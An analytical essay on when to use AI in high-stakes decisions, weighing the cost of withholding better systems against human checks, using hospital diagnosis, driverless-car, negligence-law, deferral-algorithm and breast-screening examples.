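Suppose a hospital network makes 100,000 diagnostic decisions a year. Its experts err in 5% of them, or 5,000 cases, and a new AI system would err in 4%, or 4,000. Withholding the system for a year therefore results in 1,000 avoidable errors.

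If the network adopts the system but lets experts overrule it, the combination may do slightly worse than the system alone. With the 40% catch rate and 2% false override rate used earlier, the error rate rises from 4% to about 4.3%, which adds about 320 errors a year. But the network still makes 680 fewer errors a year than it did without the system. Someone could agree that withholding the system is wrong and still want experts to make the final decision, if they think expert control is worth about 320 additional errors a year.

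Checking an AI's output takes specialists' time even when they change nothing. At six minutes a check, 100,000 checks take 10,000 hours, a year's work for five or six full-time specialists. In that time they could see 30,000 patients for 20 minutes each. The harm from checking depends on what the specialists would otherwise be doing, which no test of the AI's accuracy can measure.

The benefit lost by withholding the system grows if the system keeps improving. Suppose its error rate falls by 0.6 percentage points a year, and the network waits five years for the rate to reach 1%.

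| Year of waiting | Expert errors | Errors the AI would have made | Avoidable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 3,400 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 2,800 | 2,200 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 2,200 | 2,800 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 1,600 | 3,400 |
| Total | 25,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 |

More than half of the 11,000 avoidable errors occur in the last two years, when the system is much better than the experts but still unused. A short delay is therefore much easier to defend than a long wait for near-perfection. Zerilli and colleagues would keep a tool out of high-stakes work until it is significantly better than people, so the objection applies to them as well as to defenders of human checks.

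### RAND's estimate for driverless cars

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how many lives would be lost by withholding driverless cars. They compared releasing the cars to the public once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran 500 scenarios, two of which appear in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

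In one scenario, people can buy the cars in 2020, when they are 10% safer. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of American driving 40 years after their launch, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then trust them more, so the cars reach 80% of driving in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer than with early release. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in the short term in most of them.

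These numbers depend on assumptions that the researchers chose to explore. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) explain that the user supplies how quickly automated cars spread and improve, how much they change the amount people travel, and how quickly ordinary cars become safer. The model calculates the resulting deaths but does not predict any of these inputs.

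The most important assumption is that the cars learn mainly by driving, so keeping them off the road also slows their improvement. Waiting would do little harm if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, but Kalra and Groves thought this implausible. Waymo's record suggests they were too pessimistic, because the company achieved its large safety advantage on surface streets when its driverless miles totaled less than 0.01% of the roughly 3 trillion miles Americans drive in a year.

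Early release also saves few lives while the cars drive only slightly better than people. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the researchers found that the 10% policy could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Most of the benefit seems to come from the head start, which puts more excellent cars on the road later. A taxi service in a few cities can provide some of that head start without nationwide sales of barely better cars.

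A regulator would also struggle to apply a 10% threshold. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, put the American death rate at about one per 74 million miles. A fleet would need to drive roughly 18 billion miles, about 66 times Waymo's driverless total, to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is 10% lower. The choice of comparison could easily hide or create a 10% difference, because the most dangerous type of road in Pennsylvania has about five times the death rate of the safest. Injuries provide evidence sooner because they are more common. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a safety threshold.

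The average driver in an average car is not always the right alternative either. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that is 10% safer only because every car has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer driver makes these cars more dangerous than they would be with a person at the wheel, but the automatic braking more than offsets the added danger. A proper calculation of opportunity cost would compare the automated car with a human driver who has the same brakes. Koopman and Widen also cite an analysis in which early users of one automated driving feature crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on than with it off.

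Kalra thought the right threshold for releasing driverless cars probably lay somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. She did not recommend releasing them as soon as they passed the average driver, warning that one crash could cause a backlash that halts the industry and leads to more deaths than waiting would. Her spouse was president of Nuro, a start-up that develops driverless vehicles, when RAND published the report, but RAND says this did not influence the report.

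### Lobel's case for a duty to automate

Lawmakers tend to respond to high stakes by requiring a human in the loop. Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues in *Automation Rights* (2024) that high stakes are often a reason to automate, because mistakes do more harm and it matters more whether people or machines make fewer of them. She proposes a right to demand AI where it outperforms people and a duty to deploy it. In some circumstances she would also prohibit human intervention, so that people could not overrule the system.

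She mainly objects that critics list the faults of AI without asking how people do on the same points. She proposes comparing the two on performance, the number of people they can serve, how well they can explain themselves, how easily others can trace their failures, how fast they can improve, and who is liable for them. She argues that people rarely make this comparison fairly because they favour whatever is already in place, distrust what seems artificial, and overestimate their own abilities.

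One of her examples is a 2023 California bill that would have required human safety operators in self-driving trucks. Supporters said it would protect both safety and about 60,000 truckers' jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024. Lobel agrees with the vetoes, partly because a trucker who overrides the system could make the road more dangerous. She also wants lawmakers to deal with lost jobs separately, through retraining and social welfare, instead of defending jobs as safety measures.

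Her best precedent comes from aviation. International rules let airliners fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. Regulators require a machine to do this dangerous task because people do it less precisely. But the task is narrow, engineers can measure how well the autopilot holds its altitude, and the pilots remain in the cockpit. The rule is therefore a good model for requiring automation in one subdomain, but not for removing people from a whole job.

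Some of her other evidence is weaker. She cites a government figure that human error causes 94% of serious crashes. A flawless driver might prevent that many, but real automated drivers make errors of their own. She also cites tests in which AI diagnosed certain conditions more accurately than doctors, but tests can leave out the cases where a system does badly. A duty to deploy would legally require people to use AI despite such gaps in the evidence. Lobel's standard for cars is at least stricter than RAND's 10%, since she wants the public to accept cars that are "a lot safer" than people.

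### What negligence law requires

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, predict that once machine diagnosis is demonstrably superior, existing American malpractice law will require it in some specialties. Hospitals that relied on doctors alone would face claims when those doctors missed something, and a doctor who overruled the machine would also take a serious legal risk. Froomkin and colleagues fear this outcome and want to change the law so that doctors keep a meaningful part in diagnosis.

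Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, reaches a different conclusion about English law, arguing that better statistics alone create no duty to use an AI system or follow its advice. In Berz's view, such a duty arises only if an institution has endorsed the system and doctors know enough about it to judge when to rely on it. English law holds doctors liable for unreasonable choices, not for every wrong one. Under the *Bolam* test of 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did. *Bolitho* (1997) clarified that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a profession cannot rely on an outdated habit forever.

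One reason is that a doctor cannot easily work out the relevant risk. In Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024), Berz pointed out that a doctor may not know whether the test data resemble their own patients. The doctor must also compare the system with their own judgement, and doctors differ in skill. In the hospital network, a doctor who errs in 3% of cases would make more mistakes by always deferring to a system that errs in 4%.

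This is a good defence for the doctor but a weaker one for the network, which treats enough patients for averages to matter and can pay for studies that no single doctor could carry out. The 1,000 avoidable errors also harm patients whether or not anyone is liable for them. If NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines in England, endorsed the system and its makers explained it properly, that would largely meet Berz's own conditions. English law might then come closer to what Froomkin and colleagues predict for the United States.

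American lawyers often analyse negligence with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden (*B*) is less than the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*):

*B* < *P* × *L*

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies this formula to human checks. The burden, *B*, includes the time and mental effort of verifying an output. If a hospital buys a tool because it detects patterns that no human can see, no amount of effort would let a doctor verify its output, so *B* is effectively infinite. Htin argues that the formula then gives no guidance or, on some views, means that failing to check is not negligent.

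The formula makes most sense if *P* is the amount by which the precaution lowers the chance of harm. A check that introduces more errors than it corrects does not lower that chance, so the formula would not require it even if it were free. The same reasoning can count against withholding the AI. In the hospital network, using it prevents one error in every 100 decisions. If the average error does $20,000 of harm, the system is worth $200 a decision, and a network that could buy it for $5 a decision would struggle to justify refusing.

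Htin still wants people involved. He would find a hospital negligent if it put someone in the loop without designing the job around what people can do. He would require developers to show that their systems meet technical standards, and both hospitals and developers to monitor the systems in use and report failures. These duties move much of the burden away from the person who checks each case.

### Errors that fall on different people

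The calculations for the hospital network depend on the AI's 4% error rate. Suppose the test left out patients with an unusual anatomy, who make up 5% of cases, and the AI errs in 40% of those cases. If the 4% rate holds for the rest, the overall error rate is 5.8% (0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 40%). Deploying the AI everywhere then adds 800 errors a year instead of preventing 1,000.

The network could discover this by running the AI silently for a month while experts made all the decisions. Of about 8,300 cases, some 400 would be unusual, and the AI would get around 170 of those wrong. If the experts err in 5% of the unusual cases too, they would get about 20 wrong. If the AI turned out to be as good as promised, the month's delay would have led to about 83 avoidable errors. A month's trial is therefore well worth it here, provided that the correct diagnoses soon become known and someone looks at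 the unusual cases separately. The same argument does not support a delay of five years.

A system can also reduce total errors while making some people much worse off. If the AI improves by 0.6 points a year on ordinary cases but never on unusual ones, deploying it everywhere prevents a net 1,700 errors over five years. Patients with ordinary anatomy suffer 10,450 fewer errors, but those with unusual anatomy suffer 8,750 more. Berz warns that overall gains can hide such systematic harm to minorities.

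*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives a similar example in which automated cars halve total road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. In a more extreme example from Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, annual deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child hit in a school-zone crosswalk by a speeding car that has run a red light. Koopman expects the public to reject such a system despite the lives saved.

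The public might be wrong. The 30,000 people who would otherwise die did not choose their risk either, and rejecting the system lets them die to keep the present distribution of deaths. But the school example also involves a fault that engineers could look for and correct, so society would not have to choose between the children and everyone else for long. A new pattern of harm is a stronger reason to hold a system back when the victims gain little from it, or when its makers could remove the fault at reasonable cost.

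Waymo's figures give little reason to fear that driverless cars will shift harm onto people outside the car. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) reports 93% fewer pedestrian injuries and 84% fewer cyclist crashes than with human drivers. The freeway failures suggest that road crews may be an exception.

If companies release cars that are still worse than human drivers so that the cars can learn, they also shift risk from future road users to present ones, which Koopman and Widen call ethically controversial. RAND's 10% threshold avoids this on average, but not for every group of road users.

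### Shared faults and lost expertise

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a power substation in San Francisco cut electricity to about 130,000 homes and businesses. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who writes about trust in autonomous systems, reports that when the traffic lights went out, Waymo's cars treated the junctions as four-way stops but sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation before proceeding. Requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and cars stopped in the road, several at the same junctions.

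Slotkin considers the public reaction a double standard. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions and nobody was hurt, while crashes with human drivers kill an average of about 115 people a day in the United States. The incident also supports the complaint about expert time, because waiting for human confirmation caused at least some of the stoppages.

But the stoppages, like the Highway 101 incident, also show that cars running the same software can fail together. Koopman and Widen report 74 incidents in which San Francisco's fire department said robotaxis had interfered with its work. Nobody proved that any of these injured someone, but a fleet that stops during an earthquake could block many emergency crews at once.

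A fault shared across hospitals can quickly cancel the benefit of a lower average error rate. If a faulty update raised the hospital AI's error rate from 4% to 30% for two weeks, it would add about 1,000 errors, as many as the system was expected to prevent in a year. The network should include that risk in its calculation, but the risk alone does not justify rejecting the system. Introducing updates at one hospital first, and being able to return to the old version, would greatly reduce the number of added errors.

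Returning to the old arrangement is harder if the experts are gone. Froomkin and colleagues describe a "diagnostic monoculture", in which a specialty relies on machines for diagnosis. Demand for human specialists falls, so fewer people train. New medical records then consist mainly of the machine's own diagnoses, so developers have little independent data for finding its mistakes. If the machine consistently misdiagnoses one set of symptoms and doctors treat patients accordingly, the error may never show up in the records.

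Irreversibility is a reason for caution, but the deaths of patients while the network waits are irreversible too. The network can reduce both losses by using the AI while it continues to train specialists and gives them real cases to decide. That costs money and may reduce accuracy. Froomkin and colleagues prefer requiring a doctor to take part in machine diagnosis. They acknowledge that this would also be expensive, and it could bring back the errors doctors make when they overrule a better system.

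### Deploying where the evidence is good

The hospital network can use the AI for ordinary cases and leave unusual ones to experts, whereas RAND's scenarios and the five-year wait both treat deployment as a single decision. The AI makes 3,800 errors in the 95,000 ordinary cases, and if experts err in 5% of the other 5,000, they make 250. The total is 4,050, compared with 5,000 for experts alone and 5,800 for the AI alone. With the same yearly improvement on ordinary cases, the network prevents 10,450 errors over five years, nearly as many as the 11,000 it would have prevented if the AI had been equally good on all cases.

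This answers much of the objection to withholding without making patients with unusual anatomy worse off so that everyone else can benefit. It also fits Koopman's position better than an indefinite wait would. He wants automated cars to meet several conditions, including that they cause no more harm on average than human drivers and don't substantially raise the risk for any identifiable group. Once they meet all of the conditions, he sees no reason to wait for perfection.

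The difficulty is identifying the unusual cases. The network still does better than experts alone as long as it sends at least 46% of the unusual cases to an expert. A hospital may be able to sort its patients by something already in their records, such as earlier brain surgery. But if nobody has noticed that the AI does badly on a certain kind of patient, nobody will know to send those patients to an expert.

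Self-driving cars face a harder version of this problem because conditions can change during a journey. Engineers define the conditions a car can handle, but Koopman and Widen point out that the car must also recognise when it has left them, and it may not recognise what was missing from its training. A car trained on too few examples of people in yellow clothing might fail to recognise a road worker wearing it. Even when the car notices a problem, such as a sudden downpour, it cannot decline a journey that has already begun, so it needs a safe way to stop. Stopping in a traffic lane may protect its passengers but block a fire engine.

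## Giving each part of a task to whoever does it better

In complementary allocation, each subtask or case goes only to the person or the AI, whichever handles it better. A hospital network does this when it leaves ordinary scans to its AI and sends unusual ones to radiologists.

Most of the evidence so far concerns advice, where the AI suggests an answer to every case and a person decides, and monitoring, where the AI decides every case and a person watches for mistakes. In both arrangements, the person and the AI work on the same question, and the person has to recognise when the AI is wrong, which people do badly. Complementary allocation removes that job, but somebody has to work out which cases should go to the person and which to the AI.

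According to Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, only three of the more than 100 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues divided the task between people and AI based on their strengths. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) adds that many studies use tasks that gave no reason to expect people and machines to have different strengths. Some give untrained online workers a job that needs an expert, and others withhold information that people would normally have. The poor average result of combining people and AI is therefore weak evidence against dividing tasks well.

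### Fitts's list

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each do better. People were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time, generalising from examples and using judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine operations, calculating, and doing many things at once.

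Some of this is out of date. Software now recognises patterns in scans, and hardly anyone would still say that people are better than machines at storing information. Designers working from a fixed list are also tempted to automate everything in the machine column and leave people with the rest, which is how the operators Bainbridge described ended up with an arbitrary collection of tasks.

A more durable approach, from Rastogi and colleagues, is to ask how the person and the machine differ on a particular task. The two may have different information, as when a doctor can see how ill a patient looks and an algorithm can't. They may also have different goals. One hospital algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their need for it, which contributed to worse decisions for Black patients. These differences can outlast differences in skill, because even a more capable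 algorithm can't use information it isn't given.

### Splitting a decision into parts

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) build their main proposal on this idea. Border control, for example, includes checking passports, clearing customs and looking for drugs. An automatic gate can check passports while officers and sniffer dogs do the rest. The machine takes only the parts where it meets the high standard they set for automating a whole decision. People must not interfere with those parts and, in many cases, perhaps shouldn't know the machine's outputs, so that they can give their full attention to the work that needs them.

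Dividing a decision into smaller parts makes it more likely that a machine will meet the standard for one of them. In 2019, cars could not drive themselves safely enough, but automatic transmissions were already reliable enough that drivers did not need to watch them.

The proposal helps prevent complacency because it removes the duty to watch the machine. Dividing a task into small parts is not enough by itself. An officer who has to search bags while watching a mostly reliable passport gate will probably neglect the gate.

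Zerilli and colleagues set out six design principles. The two most important are a clear division of labour and complementarity, meaning that people and machines each do the parts that suit them. The other four are to let tasks pass back and forth where both are competent, leave users room to adapt the tool, respect existing working practices, and weigh all these aims differently in different settings.

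Their standard for the machine's share may be stricter than necessary. They want near-perfect machines because anything less seems to need a monitor. But suppose the gate misjudges 2% of passports, officers misjudge 5%, and officers who monitor the gate spoil as many of its decisions as they correct. Leaving the gate alone is then the best arrangement available, even though it is far from perfect. To be given part of a task, the machine only has to do that part better than the officers would, with or without its help.

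### Tools that are openly weaker

If no machine meets their standard, Zerilli and colleagues would sometimes accept a tool whose flaws are obvious enough to keep its users alert. Their clearest examples are programs that predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. Such a program may be useful because it finds patterns in databases too large for a judge to read. But the judge still has to answer the same question, with the program acting somewhat like an expert witness. They distinguish this form of advice from complementary allocation.

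The approach depends on the judge recognising how weak the program is. Zerilli and colleagues worry that a tired judge will rely on the program's apparently objective recommendation. They also expect complacency to return, unnoticed, as such tools improve.

Choosing a weak tool when a good one exists would be a mistake, even if the weak one keeps its checker alert. In the earlier calculation, the weaker system with an attentive checker still made nearly eight times as many errors as the better system with no checker. A weaker tool makes sense only if nothing better is available and it adds information that people lack.

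### New Zealand's accident claims

Since 1974 New Zealand has covered people's accidental injuries regardless of who was at fault. The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) receives about 2 million claims a year and accepts around 96% of them. Staff used to process every claim by hand. Zerilli and colleagues describe a system that ACC planned to introduce by the end of 2018, which could accept claims but never decline them.

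The system first checks that the claim form is complete. It then tries to match the description to a known type of accident, such as a fall or a rugby injury. Claims that fail either check go to staff. For the others, a statistical model built from 12 million past claims estimates the probability that ACC should accept. If the estimate is above a threshold that ACC has set, the system accepts the claim. If it is below, a second model scores the claim's complexity, and the system accepts simple claims and sends complex ones to staff. For example, the system would accept a claim for a cut that needs stitches, but would send staff a claim for multiple severe injuries and post-traumatic stress after a car crash.

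This design limits the harm the machine can do because the machine cannot refuse treatment to an injured person. Its worst mistake is to accept a claim that ACC should have declined. At a 96% acceptance rate, ACC declines about 80,000 claims a year. If the system wrongly accepted a quarter of those, ACC would pay for 20,000 invalid claims a year.

Zerilli and colleagues also say that staff could not do the machine's share as accurately or as quickly. The claim about speed is plausible, but they report no comparison of accuracy, and they wrote before the system launched. A model that learns from past decisions may also repeat the mistakes in them. The better argument for the system is that it saves time and its errors do little harm.

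Most high-stakes tasks have no harmless kind of error. A parole algorithm that could release prisoners but never hold them would still free some who go on to harm others, and software that could only mark scans as clear would still miss some cancers.

### The deferral rule

A more general method, called deferral, is to pass a case from the AI to a person whenever the person is likely to do better. In an older approach, dating to at least 1970, a program declines to answer when its confidence falls below a fixed level. This doesn't account for the person who takes over being better at some cases than others.

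In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel explain why it can be a mistake for a model to pass on every case it is uncertain about. Suppose a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, so it passes every suspected one to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should keep those cases despite its uncertainty. Similarly, if the doctor is biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should keep more of that group's cases.

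The deferral rule therefore compares the two. For a given type of case, let *L*(AI) be the expected loss if the AI decides, *L*(expert) the expected loss if the expert decides, and *k* the cost of the expert's time. The case should go to the expert if

*L*(expert) + *k* < *L*(AI)

If all errors are equally bad and the expert's time is free, the case simply goes to whoever is more likely to be right.

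Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases, of which 800 are routine and 200 are unusual. The AI errs on 1% of the routine cases and experts err on 4%. On the unusual cases, the AI errs on 20% and experts on 10%.

| Arrangement | Errors in routine cases | Errors in unusual cases | Total errors | Cases experts handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 8 | 40 | 48 | 0 |
| Experts alone | 32 | 20 | 52 | 1,000 |
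| Perfect split | 8 | 20 | 28 | 200 |
| Split with 10% of each group misrouted | 10.4 | 22 | 32.4 | 260 |

The AI and the experts are almost equally good overall, but dividing the cases between them removes more than 40% of the errors. The division doesn't have to be exact. If the hospital sends 10% of each group to the wrong place, the total number of errors rises only to about 32. The split does better than the AI alone until the hospital misroutes about 45% of each group.

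Asking the same experts to check every case might not reduce errors at all. With the 40% catch rate and 2% false override rate used earlier, they would correct about 19 of the AI's 48 errors and add about 19 of their own, so the hospital would pay for 1,000 checks and still have about 48 errors.

### Training a router

Cases are rarely labelled "routine" or "unusual" in advance. Madras and colleagues introduced "learning to defer", in which a program learns from past cases both how to answer and when to pass a case to the expert. For each past case, the developers need the correct answer and the expert's decision.

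Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, do this by giving a neural network one additional possible output, "defer". The network divides a total score of 1 among its possible outputs. Let *q*(correct) be the share it gives the right answer and *q*(defer) the share it gives deferral. Training tries to minimise this loss:

−log *q*(correct) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log *q*(defer)

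The network reduces its loss by giving the right answer a higher score and, only if the expert was right, by giving deferral a higher score too. Suppose that on a certain type of case the expert is right 80% of the time and the AI's best answer is right 60% of the time. A perfectly trained network would give deferral a score of 0.8/1.8, or 44%, and its own best answer 0.6/1.8, or 33%. Deferral has the higher score, so the case goes to the expert. Both scores have the same divisor, so the higher one always belongs to whichever is more likely to be right.

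A simpler method is to train the AI first, then estimate how reliable the AI and the expert each are on every case and compare the two estimates. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the AI is too simple to learn everything. In their example, most cases follow a pattern that the expert knows perfectly but the AI cannot represent, and the rest follow a pattern the AI could easily learn. When the AI is trained alone, it is fitted to both patterns and learns neither. Training it together with the router allows it to leave the first pattern to the expert and learn the second.

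Much of the early evidence for learning to defer, including Mozannar and Sontag's test on chest X-rays, comes from simulated experts. A simulated expert doesn't get tired or change its behavior when a machine chooses the cases. Real experts also differ from one another, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes methods for choosing among several experts, each with their own costs. A hospital would need many decisions from each doctor to use such a method well.

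### Dividing cases by the AI's confidence

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested a division of this kind. They asked 1,501 online participants to judge whether statements were true, and showed them the probability that each was true as estimated by GPT-4o, a language model, without internet access. They measured how accurate people were at each level of the AI's confidence and used the results to work out the best division. They then tested it and four other designs on new participants.

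When the AI put the probability at 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, while the AI could do no better than chance. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, participants would have been right more often if they had copied it. The best design therefore had the AI judge the statements it was confident about and people judge the rest.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
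| People decide and always see the estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide and see a simplified, three-level estimate | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain statements added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Almost all the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and the AI. The benefit was small, 1.6 points over the AI alone, because people were not very good at the uncertain statements either. It shrinks with a stronger model.

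The participants' main mistake was to overrate their own judgement, whereas the radiologists in the earlier chest X-ray experiment gave the AI too little weight and counted the same evidence twice. Both experiments support giving most cases to either the person or the AI alone, which suggests that the result does not depend on one particular bias.

Advice can work if its designers account for how people respond to it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, had participants make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from different algorithms. The best algorithm was designed for people who follow a recommendation only when they are unsure. Participants who used it did better than both people without help and any of the algorithms alone. But this approach requires designers to predict when people will comply, which an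 employer can avoid by assigning each case to either a person or an algorithm.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening is a promising task to divide between AI and radiologists because they tend to find different cancers. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared an AI with the first radiologist to read each of 249,402 Danish screenings. When the AI was set to raise false alarms at the same rate as the radiologists, the two flagged similar numbers of cancers, 1,273 and 1,291. But the AI flagged 117 of the cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed later, while the first readers flagged only 39.

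Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European screening programmes. In one group of a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, an AI gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how one radiologist read each scan with a low or intermediate score, and two read each scan with a high score. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

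*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The table also includes the counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
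| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (diagnosed after a clear screening) | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An earlier analysis of the same trial found that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, radiologists read nearly nine in ten scans only once. The hospitals therefore found more cancers with far less of the radiologists' time and without more false alarms.

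The evidence that women avoided later cancers is weaker. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that the rate was not more than 20% higher, and it did. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have appeared only after the two-year follow-up, or never have caused harm. But the AI group's advantage in detection held for invasive cancers, which are generally more dangerous.

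The trial supports using AI to decide where radiologists spend their time, but it did not fully test giving each part of the task to whoever does it better, because a radiologist read every scan. It also cannot separate the benefit of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists. The trial cannot show how much the remaining reader added, because it had no group in which the AI worked alone.

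### Why uneven reliability can help

The hospital's split works because the AI is much worse at some cases than others, and the hospital can tell which. This can also make it cheaper to motivate people. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others is preferable in Bastani and Cachon's incentive model to one that is equally reliable at everything.

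Suppose two systems each make 20 errors in 1,000 cases. One spreads its errors evenly, while the other makes all of them in 100 cases that anyone can recognise, such as handwritten forms. A worker has to check an average of 50 outputs to find each error in the first system, but only five in the second if they check just those 100 cases. If each check takes $2 worth of effort and the worker is paid only for finding errors, the reward per error must be at least $100 for the first system and $10 for the second, even if the worker never misses an error.

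This gives the worker a good reason to stay alert, which is the advantage Zerilli and colleagues wanted from weaker tools. Unlike using a weaker tool, it doesn't require the employer to accept worse performance on the other 900 cases.

A less accurate system may therefore be a better one to share work with. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies people who choose when to hand a decision to an AI and don't review what it does. If users let an AI agent book their holidays but never their business trips, its developers should concentrate on holidays, even if the agent gets worse at business trips and its average score falls. Finding the best design is computationally hard in general, but in simulations developers often came close by repeatedly retraining the system on the cases users gave it.

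Dividing tasks this way depends on people knowing where the AI is weak. A driver who can't see a concealed driveway ahead will treat that stretch of road like any other when deciding whether to let the car drive. Language models are especially hard to judge, because some tasks that seem trivial to people are difficult for machines, and vice versa. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) cites a study in which consultants could become less productive with AI when they misjudged which tasks suited it.

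### Mistakes the AI is confident about

A router that relies on the AI's confidence will miss the cases where the AI is confidently wrong. It probably would not have brought in a person when the superhuman Go program kept playing as though its ring of stones were safe.

These mistakes can remove most of the benefit of a split. Suppose 50 of the hospital's 200 unusual cases look routine to the AI, so it keeps them. They are only 5% of all the hospital's cases, but the AI is least accurate on them and gets 40% wrong, which is 20 errors. The AI also makes 8 errors in the routine cases, and the experts make 15 in the other 150 unusual cases. The total is 43, only five fewer than the AI would make alone.

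Radiologists may also miss the cancers that an AI misses. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* tested an AI that scored mammograms from 1 to 10, on a sample with an unusually large number of cancers. About 80% of the 1,254 cancers had a score of 10, but 26 had a score of 1. If the programme had let the AI clear every scan scored 1, it would have missed those 26 cancers. But radiologists had found only three of them at screening. The other 23 were interval cancers, which the radiologists had also missed.

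A hospital can expose an AI's confident mistakes by having a person decide each case independently and looking for disagreements. The tiebreaker arrangement in *Beyond AI advice* does this, but it needs one person for every case and a second for the 22% to 49% on which the first disagrees with the AI, depending on the dataset. Sending a small random sample of the AI's cases to experts who cannot see its answers takes less work. This won't protect patients outside the sample from mistakes, and a rare fault may take a long time to appear, but the hospital can learn which cases it should stop giving to the AI.

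### People left with only the hard cases

A hospital that sends experts only unusual cases cannot assume that they will perform as they did on a normal mix. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists had found 61% of these cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the study, radiologists working without AI found 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women.

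The most likely explanation is that the radiologists expected more cancer and became quicker to suspect it, although people may also be less careful about false alarms when no real patient is waiting. Something similar could happen with ACC's claims. If the system automatically accepted 80% of claims, all correctly, staff would decline one in five of the claims they saw, up from one in 25. They might start to doubt every claim they saw, even though most would still be valid.

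Hard cases are also tiring, and an expert who never sees ordinary ones may lose a sense of what is normal. In the hospital example, if the experts' error rate on unusual cases rose from 10% to 15%, the split would produce 38 errors instead of 28. At 20%, the split would be no better than the AI alone. The hospital therefore needs to measure its experts' error rate on the cases they will receive. It could also give them some ordinary cases, though this would lead to a few more errors.

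### Subtasks that do not come apart

Some tasks are hard to divide because each step depends on the one before. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, use the example of a data scientist who defines a question, finds the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. If the AI does the middle three steps in one go, the data scientist checks only the finished draft. Taking back one of those steps adds a handover and perhaps another check.

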